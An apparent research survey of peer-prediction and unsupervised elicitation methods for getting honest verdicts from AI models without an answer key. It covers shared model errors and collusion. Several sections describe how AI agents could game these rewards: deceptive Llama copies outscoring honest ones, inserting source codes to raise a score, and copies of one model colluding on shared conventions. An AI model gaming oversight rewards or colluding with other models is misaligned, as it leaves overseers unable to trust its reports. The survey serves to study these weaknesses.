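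The payment formula gives a better idea of what would happen without the restriction. A discriminator's average payment is proportional to h², where h is 1 for honest reporting, −1 for swapped answers and 0 for verdicts unrelated to its signal. This curve is convex, so the concavity assumption fails even near honesty whenever the peers are informative. But a discriminator that starts with h above zero, meaning its verdicts are mostly honest, still earns more by becoming fully honest. One that starts with mostly swapped answers earns more by swapping all of them, and one that starts at exactly zero has no incentive to move in either direction. The payment may therefore be enough for an ordinary model, whose verdicts are mostly honest to begin with, but it could make the problem worse in a model that has already learned to give false verdicts.

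The accuracy gains also don't seem to come simply from honesty. On ARC-Challenge, the least accurate discriminator improved from 57.2% to 86.2%, while the most accurate improved from 82.9% to 85.0%. In the theory, an honest discriminator reports the judgment it started with, so becoming honest shouldn't make it more accurate than that judgment. Chen and colleagues say that the game elicits knowledge the models already had. The weaker models may instead have moved towards their peers' verdicts. The algorithm can adjust a discriminator's answer to each question separately, whereas the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes one rule for all questions. To find out whether the determinant payment is responsible for the gains, someone would have to run the same game but with the three discriminators rewarded simply for agreeing.

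### Asking whether two texts share a source

A developer can ask a model which of two texts is better even without an answer key. Robertson and Koyejo compared this with asking the same model whether the two texts come from the same source, which is the question their mutual-information score is based on. They used ten datasets of translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. For each document, a model wrote about 30 versions under different instructions. Some instructions asked for a faithful text or a change of style, and others asked the model to distort the content or make little effort. A good measure should give the first group of texts higher scores than the second.

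GPT-4o-mini both judged quality and detected shared sources. Its same-source scores separated good texts from bad ones in all ten datasets, by 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. Its quality judgements, made without access to the original document, separated them by more than half a standard deviation in only four datasets, and in three it preferred the bad texts. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it favoured summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories in 78% of comparisons, but human-written reference summaries in only 12%.

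The judge did much better when it could read the original document. It then passed the half-a-standard-deviation mark in nine datasets, and it separated the groups better than the same-source score did on a set of literary translations and a set of medical papers. The judge's advantage on these two sets grew when Robertson and Koyejo repeated the test with the larger Llama-3.3-70B in both roles. The case for the same-source score is therefore strongest where the judge can't see or can't understand the material the texts are about.

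Large differences between group averages can hide many individual mistakes. A stricter test measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair of one faithful and one bad text, with chance at 50%. The same-source score ranked the faithful pair higher 70% to 77% of the time for translations and summaries, but only 54% of the time for reviews of scientific papers, which of the three tasks is the most like judging whether research is sound. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the weak result for reviews to extreme compression, since a review keeps so little of the paper that two good reviews may have little in common. Performance was best when the source was about ten times as long as the text, because nearly complete copies are also hard to tell apart. They had expected it to fall steadily as texts got shorter relative to their sources.

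The researchers also made four superficial changes to the texts that added no useful information, such as padding them or inserting short codes derived from the source. On summaries of Reddit posts, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while the judge that did not see the original text stayed close to chance. But all four changes raised the same-source score, one of them only slightly. This does little harm if a developer only wants to rank texts. If the score were used as a training reward, models could learn to add such codes.

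Nobody trained a model against this score, and Robertson and Koyejo did not test agents that deliberately write whatever is most likely to overlap with another agent's text. They note that their method measures "information shared with peers, not correctness" and recommend using it alongside other judgments.

### Labels that predict one another

A related method needs only one model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a large set of unlabelled statements and ask a pretrained model to label them true or false. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels in which each label is easiest to predict from all the others. It measures this by

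Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements)

where yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ and P is the model's own probability. The other labels play the part of a reference report, but there are no separate agents with private signals, and nobody is paid. Wen and colleagues hope that the true-or-false distinction is already so clear to the model that correct labels will fit together better than any others.

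Scoring labels only by their predictability can favour useless ones. Suppose half of 100 statements are true. With correct labels, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other 99, for a total log probability of −10.5. If every label is "true", the model might give each one 0.99, for a total of −1.0. The identical labels score higher although they carry no information, as in an uninformative equilibrium. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labelled true. Without the penalty, the algorithm almost always gave every statement the same label on one of their tasks, but rarely did so on another.

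Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions this causes. It keeps a change that raises the score, and sometimes one that lowers it, especially early on, so it doesn't get stuck.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from an answer key. The table shows accuracy on new questions:

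| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators) |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The last task is the most relevant to answers that people can't check, because human annotators got only about 60% right. The algorithm elicited information from the model that its supervisors didn't have, and it did so without their help.

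In a larger test, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It was better at chat and safety, but worse at mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model graded the assistants, so the result depends partly on that model's preferences. A chat assistant built from the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 outperformed a version trained with human supervision.

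The method can find only distinctions that are already natural to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and used the algorithm to label which of two poems was better. The labels matched this reader's preferences no better than chance, because mentioning the sun plays no part in how the model judges poems.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to its answers to all the questions, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. They treat debate as an exact way of maximizing coherence and ICM as a close relative. Their main theorem concerns methods that combine a few correct labels with a preference for answers that are probable under some prior. The guaranteed accuracy is highest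 for the prior closest to the process that produced the correct answers. A pretrained language model is the best available prior because it has learned from so much text. On this account, the supervision comes from the training data, so the most coherent answers may repeat any mistake that is widespread in that data.

### How much does mutual predictability contribute?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with simpler methods that never calculate how well the labels predict one another. In one method, they asked the model for its labels, removed contradictions and trained the model on the rest. On the mathematics and helpfulness tasks, this nearly matched training on correct labels. In another, called bootstrapping, they used the model's first answers as examples for a second round, and the second round's answers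 as examples for a third. For the helpfulness task, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it many correctly labelled examples. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model what kind of answer is wanted.

They also had trouble reproducing the original results. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of the labels on the helpfulness task rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. On TruthfulQA, the rule for removing contradictions used the answer key to decide which answers had to share a label, so it may have leaked information about the right answers. A stray space at the end of the original prompts had also made the untrained models look worse than they were.

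The amount of computation ICM needs is another obstacle. It recalculates the probability of every existing label each time it considers a new one, so doubling the number of statements roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 statements with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

These results show that the original benchmarks were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. Mutual predictability may still be useful, since bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

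### Something clearer than the truth

Another reason the benchmarks were easy is that no other feature in them was more salient to the model than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without this advantage. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needed much less compute and produced similarly accurate labels. They also tested methods that search the model's internal activity for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

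In one dataset, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and a fictional character agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, because they partly labelled solutions by whether the character agreed with them. Extra punctuation marks usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. In another dataset, the task in the prompt was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, so labels can be fully consistent with each other without answering the intended question.

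A second difficulty is that real data may contain very few examples of what the developer is looking for. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples that were all or almost all safe. No method that learned from these examples ranked more than 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. A method trained on an easier task with known answers reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

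The third difficulty is that some questions have no definite answer. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgments, the methods gave answers with about the same confidence for both. Averaging many methods, or adding some labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems reliably.

Canavan and colleagues found all of these failures because they had an answer key. A developer using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people miss would not have one, and might not learn that the method had failed until after the harm had occurred.

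## What the agents must know, and what shared errors do

Methods that rely on truth being the clearest pattern in the data failed on Canavan and colleagues' datasets. Every payment rule also depends on assumptions, which the table lists and which are mostly about what the agents know and how their signals are related. The only new mechanism is peer scoring, which *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) proposes for AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown.

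| Mechanism | Who must know the prior | How signals must be related | Agents and questions | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Nobody | No condition | 1 agent, 1 question | The true answer, at least sometimes |
| Proxy scoring | Nobody, but the forecaster must expect the stand-in to equal her own belief on average | No further condition | A crowd, 1 question | Nothing |
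| Self-resolving market | All traders, who must share it | Independent once the truth is fixed | Many traders, 1 question | Nothing |
| Miller and colleagues' mechanism | The principal and the agents, who must share it | Different signals imply different forecasts of a peer's answer | 2 agents, 1 question | Nothing |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism | Nobody | Peers match more often on the same question than on different ones | 2 agents, 3 questions | Nothing |
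| Determinant mechanism | Nobody, and agents may disagree about it | The same on every question, with a nonzero determinant | 2 agents, 4 yes-or-no questions | Nothing |
| Source, target and expert | All three, who must share it | The source's answer changes the forecast of the target's | 3 agents, 1 question | Nothing |
| Bayesian truth serum | The agents, who must share it | Agents with the same signal make the same prediction | A large crowd, 1 question | Nothing |
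| Witkowski and Parkes's version | The agents, who must share it | Seeing a flaw makes a peer more likely to see one | 3 agents, 1 yes-or-no question | Nothing |
| Peer scoring | The principal must know what each type of agent believes, but agents may disagree | Different types hold different beliefs about their peers | 2 agents, 1 question | The agents' actions |
| Debate | Nobody | No condition | 2 debaters, 1 question | The last small claim in dispute |

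### How the assumptions fail

A wrong prior can reward lying, as it did in Miller and colleagues' mechanism, and this can still happen when an expert makes the forecasts. Suppose the expert believes that 70% of documents are flawed, when the true figure is 20%. The expert then forecasts a 67% chance that the target will say "flawed" if the source says "flawed", and a 36% chance if the source says "sound". A source who saw a flaw puts that chance at 48%, so under the logarithmic rule she expects to earn 0.04 more by saying "sound".

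The Bayesian truth serum uses no expert, but each checker must expect the others to start from the same prior as she does. Suppose a checker who saw "flawed" expects 48% of the answers to be "flawed", but thinks her colleagues are alarmists who will predict 60%. Her honest answer will then probably be less common than predicted, so she expects an information score of −0.55 for it, compared with 0.11 for "sound".

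Signals can also be more detailed than the available answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who must call an essay "high" or "low" but have a finer impression of its quality. Mechanisms that are truthful for two-valued signals generally fail in this case, because graders near the dividing line can gain by misreporting. For example, suppose a checker notices an odd phrase that raises her probability of a flaw from 20% to 30%. The principal wants her to say "flawed" only if a flaw is more likely than not. But she now gives a peer a 28% chance of saying "flawed", above the usual 22%, so her expected payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is higher if she says "flawed" too.

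A mechanism can also fail if it has too few agents or questions, as Prelec's formula does in a group of three. A debate rewards the wrong side if the judge gets the last claim wrong.

### Replacing the common prior with a crowd

The common prior is the least realistic of these assumptions. The determinant mechanism avoids it by using several similar questions. Qiu and colleagues keep the single question and assume instead that each participant and each expert draws a prior at random from the same distribution. Their algorithm averages the experts' probabilities before it takes logarithms, so a source gains little from a lie that suits one expert's unusual views.

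Their Theorem 2 uses two constants, both measured in logarithms. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's. L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. With n participants, m experts and A possible answers, honesty is an equilibrium up to a gain of ε, with probability 1 − δ, if m and n are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ)

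In the checking example, one "flawed" report raises the probability of another from 0.22 to 0.482, which makes I₀ about 0.8. If some checkers think "flawed" reports are twice as common as others think, L₀ is about 0.7. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 480 × ln 70, so the theorem requires about 2,040 participants and the same number of experts. Even then, the permitted gain from lying equals the average payment for honesty, 0.050. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 12,600 of each.

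The true requirement may be higher still, because the proof's term for the experts contains ε² where the stated bound has ε. At ε = 0.05, that term alone requires about 25,600 experts. Written answers also raise the stated bound because there are so many possible ones. With answers of up to 1,023 characters, it rises to about 2.4 million, even if I₀ and L₀ stay the same. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't explain its success.

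The guarantee is also *ex ante*, meaning it averages over the priors an agent might have. An agent with unusual views may still gain by lying. Suppose a checker believes that 70% of documents are flawed, while the experts' average is 20%. If she finds nothing wrong with a document, she expects to earn 0.11 more by saying "flawed" than by reporting honestly.

### A principal who knows what the agents believe

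Bergemann and colleagues let agents have different priors but demand more of the principal. An agent's type covers what it wants, what it can do and what it believes, including what it believes about the other agents. Each agent reports its type. The principal looks up the probabilities that this type gives to its peers' types, and scores them against the peers' reports with a version of the quadratic rule:

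Λ × (2b(t) − Σ b²)

Here b(t) is the probability, under the reported type, of what the peers actually report, the sum runs over everything they might have reported, and Λ sets the size of the reward.

In their example, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents are of type H. If it is 0, one is H and the other is L, and either may be the L. Each agent prefers to take action 1, but the principal wants both actions to match the state. An H agent gives its peer a 2/3 chance of being H, while an L agent is certain that its peer is H. With Λ = 1, the scores are:

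| | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If its peer is honest, an H agent expects 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for lying, while an L agent expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. So either type gains 2/9 by being honest. The principal then asks for action 1 if both report H, and for action 0 otherwise. The reward also subtracts whatever an agent gains from action 1, and an infinite penalty deters disobedience. The two agents in this example share a prior, but the scores would work without a shared prior because they use only each type's own beliefs.

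If lying could gain an agent up to M in some other way, Λ must be at least M divided by the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. In the example, the squared distance is 2/9, so Λ = 4.5 is enough when M = 1. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit, which is more plausible when the reward is a number used in training than when it is money.

The method fails if two types hold the same beliefs about their peers. An AI system that wants to help and one that wants to deceive might well expect the same of other systems, in which case no reward of this kind could separate them. The principal also needs a complete list of possible types, with the goals and beliefs of each. In general, the reward also depends on the true state. Qiu and colleagues don't need this list because an expert supplies the probabilities. Bergemann and colleagues present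 their result as a benchmark, and would like mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of agents' beliefs.

### Paying for whatever the agents share

Even when all these assumptions hold, peer mechanisms reward whatever the agents have in common, and this need not be the truth. Suppose half the documents have even reference numbers and half have odd ones. If every checker says "flawed" for even numbers and "sound" for odd ones, they always agree without opening a document. Their average payments would be:

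| Payment | Honest checkers | Checkers who follow the number |
|---|---|---|
| One point for agreement | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.115 | 0.500 |
| Mutual information, in nats (natural-log units) | 0.050 | 0.693 |
| Determinant mechanism, four documents | 0.013 | 0.250 |

When scores are based on mutual information, checkers earn nearly 14 times as much by following an irrelevant reference number as by reading the documents. The Bayesian truth serum resists this somewhat better. With equal weights, its scores always sum to zero, so following the number doesn't raise the group's total, though it still saves the checkers the reading. An expert who can see the number and knows how the checkers use it also removes the advantage, because the expert predicts the target's answer perfectly before hearing from the source, and the source then earns nothing.

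This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare honesty with other ways of turning the same signal into a report. Distorting what a checker found in a document can't add information about what her peer found. But the reference number is a second signal. If the other checkers are honest, a lone checker who follows the number earns nothing under the last three rules, because the number is unrelated to their findings. So honesty remains an equilibrium, but following the number is another one that pays more. Counting the number as part of the signal doesn't help, because checkers who reported both the number and their findings would share 0.743 nats of information, of which only 0.050 would come from reading the documents.

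Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. A student who grades an essay can judge its length and grammar at a glance, but judging its quality takes work. Their theorems cover every mechanism that uses only the agents' reports, doesn't need the prior and works for any group of three or more. For each such mechanism, there is a setting in which all the agents would prefer an equilibrium based on a signal that takes little effort to observe to the honest equilibrium.

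The proof starts with two kinds of signal that the mechanism can elicit, the first of which pays at least as well as the second. It then considers a setting in which the first is irrelevant but easy to obtain, and the second is the one the principal wants. Payments depend only on the reports, so they don't change, and agents who report the first signal earn at least as much without the effort of careful reading. To rule this out, the principal needs some information from outside the reports, such as a trusted evaluator's verdict on a few of the essays.

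A principal who knows the checkers' error rates has a partial defence, because honest checkers should agree on only 77% of documents. But agents could follow the number on some documents and read the rest.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models may share something irrelevant without looking for it, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

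p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Each checker in the running example misses 30% of flawed documents. If their errors are independent, both miss 9%. If ρ is 0.6, both miss 21.6%.

The same correlation raises the checkers' scores. If their false alarms are also correlated at 0.6, the mutual information between two honest checkers rises from 0.050 to 0.241, although neither has become more accurate. Training on that score could therefore favour models that share blind spots.

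Several studies suggest that correlations of this size are common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes. Each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The measure probably overstates the models' shared mistakes, because it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters who both said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1.

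Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, asked three models to decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, partly because the study gave all three the same search results. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time. On one question, whether a budget bill would become law and cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, all three found evidence that the cuts would be large enough but answered no, because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. The right answer was yes, and no vote among them could have revealed it.

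In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. To find how many independent votes k correlated judges are worth, Kohli uses

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 2.18 for the nine. However many judges join, the figure can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On the same items, the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where models consistently read a sentence differently from most people.

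*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that are less sensitive to extreme values. Kohli's formula puts all four studies on one scale:

| Study | Models | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.74–0.82 | 1.2 |
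| Kota | 3 | 0.53–0.69 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 on average | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 | 0.65–0.83 on average | 1.2–1.5 |

Adding models therefore soon stops helping, and nobody has the hundreds of independent agents that some theorems require. In the checking example, the self-resolving market needed 15 later signals, which 15 models with correlations like these would not supply.

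Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from the models' internal activity and found a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree more often on wrong answers.

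Reports alone can't show whether agreement comes from independent work. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the same set of reports can justify different conclusions, depending on whether the reports share a source. In an experiment, a language model wrote up to 32 reports from one piece of evidence, and a simple method combined them as if they were independent. The method's range of likely values contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow.

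Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test does not detect the error.

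### Whether debate has the same weakness

A flaw that neither debater notices never reaches the judge. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, each miss 30% of flaws. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, Bob notices only 28% of the flaws that Alice misses. With independent errors, he would notice 70%. In Kota's experiment, 114 of the 203 wrong majority verdicts were unanimous, so there was no dissenter to object.

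Debate gives better incentives, though. Output agreement discourages a checker from reporting a flaw that others have probably missed, whereas in a debate Bob wins by pointing it out. He also looks for mistakes in Alice's argument, so he may find more than he would by answering the question separately. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic that was a second copy of the proposer still improved some judges' verdicts considerably. Debate can also require someone to argue the unpopular side. In the Medicaid case, a debater assigned to argue for "yes" could have challenged the demand for explicit confirmation.

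*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Debate might recover some of the correct minority answers that a vote discards, because a model defending one can explain it.

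Simply letting models read one another's reasoning doesn't achieve this. When Kota tried it, accuracy was only about 76%. Models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of two out of more than 3,500. Kota blames the drop in accuracy on confident models talking others out of correct answers, but a net loss of two is too small to explain most of it.

Block-sensitivity debate offers some protection even when both debaters have the same blind spot. Because Bob draws sub-claims at random, a mistake that neither debater has noticed can still reach the judge. The judge must then recognise it, which a human might do but another copy of the same model probably wouldn't.

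## What happens when agents collude

Agents that share a blind spot agree by accident and score well, but agents could also coordinate their answers on purpose. In a truthful equilibrium, no agent can gain by lying while the others are honest, but a group that lies together may gain a great deal.

### One liar or all of them

The table shows the difference in the checking example, in average points per document:

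| Payment | Dishonest strategy | Everyone is honest | One checker uses the strategy | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic peer prediction | Always say "sound" | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.979 |
| Logarithmic score, expert with fixed probabilities | Always say "flawed" | 0.050 | −0.147 | 0.784 |
| Logarithmic score, expert that learns from the reports | Always say "flawed" | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |

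Under the quadratic rule, a lone checker who always says "sound" loses 0.025 points. If all the checkers do it, each gains 0.131 points without having to open the document.

In the second row, the expert expects honest reports and never updates that expectation. It keeps treating "flawed" as a rare answer, so the source earns 0.784 points every time, almost 16 times the honest average. An expert that learns from the reports soon predicts "flawed" with certainty, and the source then earns nothing.

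Such an agreement can spread from a minority. Under the quadratic rule, a checker who saw a flaw earns more by saying "sound" once more than about 35% of her peers always say it. With the fixed expert, a checker who saw nothing wrong earns more by saying "flawed" once about 17% of her peers always say it.

The theorem that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty applies only if the expert adapts to how the participants actually behave. In the proof by Qiu and colleagues, the expert does this, so it would learn to ignore a participant that always gives the same answer. In their experiments, however, the experts were ordinary models without training for the task. Each saw only three of the target's earlier answers, which may reveal some of its habits but not a whole strategy. Their algorithm also computes a score that could train the experts, but they didn't use it, partly because weak models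 tend not to be deceptive. That is a reason to trust the expert's honesty, but an honest expert can still misjudge how the participants behave.

Even an expert that learns can't prevent all collusion. If the checkers base their answers on a shared, secret coin toss for each document, the expert can't predict the toss, and these checkers earn as much as the ones who followed the reference numbers. Copies of one model might be able to replace the coin with any feature of the document that they all treat alike and the expert overlooks.

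### Paid participants who learned to lie together

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people would find these better-paid equilibria. They recruited 1,988 online workers for 861 games based on a Halloween story. In the story, a group of children visits one of two types of house. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but one gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child according to how their claim compares with the other children's claims. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round.

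In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and the clown compared each player's claim with that of one other player. A player earned $1.50 if both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and 10 or 30 cents if the claims differed. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's whatever they had received rose from 8% to about 46%, and no more than 5% of games ended in honesty. Players averaged $1.13 a round, more than the $0.91 that honest players would have averaged.

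In the second version, both kinds of match earned $1.50, which the researchers hoped would make it harder to settle on one answer. About a third of the players began by reporting honestly. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of candies, and players noticed. By the end, 36% of games had settled on claiming gummy bears and fewer than 4% on honest reporting. The researchers used a statistical model to infer these strategies from the players' claims, and a simpler method gave nearly the same results.

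Other participants played alone and earned 90 cents a round whatever they reported. Two thirds of them still told the truth in every round.

This comparison is less damaging to peer prediction than it looks. Players only had to name a candy, so honesty took no effort and a flat fee worked well. It would work less well if they had to read a long document first. The flat-fee players also played alone, unlike the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of having other players. The instructions also stressed that players could claim either candy and never mentioned that honesty was an equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that a real surveyor would have every reason to encourage honesty. Shnayder and colleagues also cite another study from 2014 in which uninformative equilibria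 didn't seem to be a problem.

Finally, the same players met in every round, which gave them time to learn one another's habits. Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the groups in a future experiment. The repeated play is a serious limitation when applying the results to a survey that people answer once. Training a language model resembles the experiment more closely, because the model answers many questions and its behaviour changes in response to the rewards.

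### When most of the models deceive

Qiu and colleagues ran a related test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to give false but convincing answers. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest copies scored higher when there was only one deceiver. When two or three copies deceived, the deceivers scored higher, so training on those scores would have rewarded deception.

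The much smaller SmolLM-360M did better as the expert. Honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when one or two of the four deceived, and the results were mixed when three did. The researchers also calculated how one copy's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. With this expert, a copy would score higher overall by being honest, even when most of the others were deceptive.

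These deceivers weren't colluding, however. All had been told to deceive, but they hadn't agreed on what to say, and nobody had trained them to raise their scores. Three copies that agreed on the same false answer would make one another's answers easier to predict, and would probably score higher than three that lied separately. The SmolLM result is therefore encouraging for cases where most agents lie separately, but it gives little evidence about an organised group.

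Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only an agent that deceives alone. They suggest aiming for guarantees like those for Byzantine faults in computing, where a system keeps working if only a limited share of its parts are faulty.

### Many questions and random partners

Mechanisms that compare answers across several questions give no reward to agents who answer every question the same way, but agents who follow a shared pattern, such as basing their answers on the reference numbers, still earn more than they would by answering honestly.

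Random matching, as in the picture-labelling game, makes it harder for particular agents to reach an agreement. Lehmann thinks scoring whole groups against each other, as in reciprocal scoring, does too. Neither helps against a convention that everyone already follows. If all the agents are copies of one model, random matching pairs each agent with another copy, which may follow the same convention.

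### Payments designed against coalitions

If a mechanism compares each report with only one other and there are two possible answers, at least one dishonest equilibrium pays more than honesty. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) avoids this by comparing each report with several others. They reason that even good products sometimes disappoint a buyer, so complete agreement among honest reviewers should be unusual. Their payments are therefore highest when all but one of the other reports agree.

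A version for four checkers could work like this. A checker earns two points if she says "flawed" and exactly two of her three peers do too. She earns one point if she says "sound" and exactly two of her peers do too. Otherwise she earns nothing. With honest peers, her expected payments are:

| | She says "flawed" | She says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| She saw "flawed" | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| She saw "sound" | 0.12 | 0.24 |

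Honesty is an equilibrium and gives an average reward of 0.31. If all four always give the same answer, their reward is zero. Having all four swap the two answers is not stable, because a checker who saw a flaw would then gain by saying so.

But the four could agree that three of them will always say "flawed" and the fourth "sound". The three would earn two points each and the fourth nothing, for a total of 6, almost five times the 1.26 that four honest checkers earn together. The fourth has no reason to cooperate unless the others share their points or they all take turns. If one person controlled all four checkers, it wouldn't matter which of them earned the points.

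Jurca and Faltings work out what payments can achieve against different kinds of coalition, assuming that the principal knows the prior and that agents outside the coalition are honest:

| Coalition | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone, all following the same rule | Honesty can be the only such equilibrium, with at least four agents |
| Everyone, with different rules for different agents | Dishonest equilibria always remain, but none need be better for everyone |
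| Everyone, after comparing what they saw | No payment can make honesty strictly best |
| Everyone, with shared payments | No defence is possible |
| Up to half of the agents, without shared payments | Honesty can usually be best whatever the other colluders do |
| More than half, without shared payments | Honesty can't be best whatever the other colluders do, but it can still be an equilibrium |
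| One owner of all the reports but one | Honesty can maximize the owner's total payment, at a high cost |

The third row is most relevant to AI systems that share a memory or a message channel. Once a checker knows what her peers will report, her highest-paying report no longer depends on what she saw in the document. The principal must therefore prevent the agents from sharing information until they have reported.

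The last row gives more reason for hope. If one person owns nine of ten accounts, the principal can set the payments so that the owner's total depends on how well the nine reports together forecast the tenth. This amounts to a proper scoring rule that uses the one honest report in place of the truth. A developer with many copies of one model and a single independent checker would be in a similar position.

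Guarding against collusion becomes expensive as coalitions grow. In 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 agents, guarding against colluders who don't share payments added almost nothing to the cost when they made up less than a third of the agents. Beyond a third, the cost rose exponentially. When one owner controlled the coalition, the cost began to rise steeply at about half of the agents. Jurca and Faltings assume that the principal knows the size of the coalition, though they expect that in practice payments designed for a large coalition will deter smaller ones.

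They considered only equilibria in which nobody answers at random. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* also covers random strategies, and shows that in the settings it studies, payments can be set so that agents earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other.

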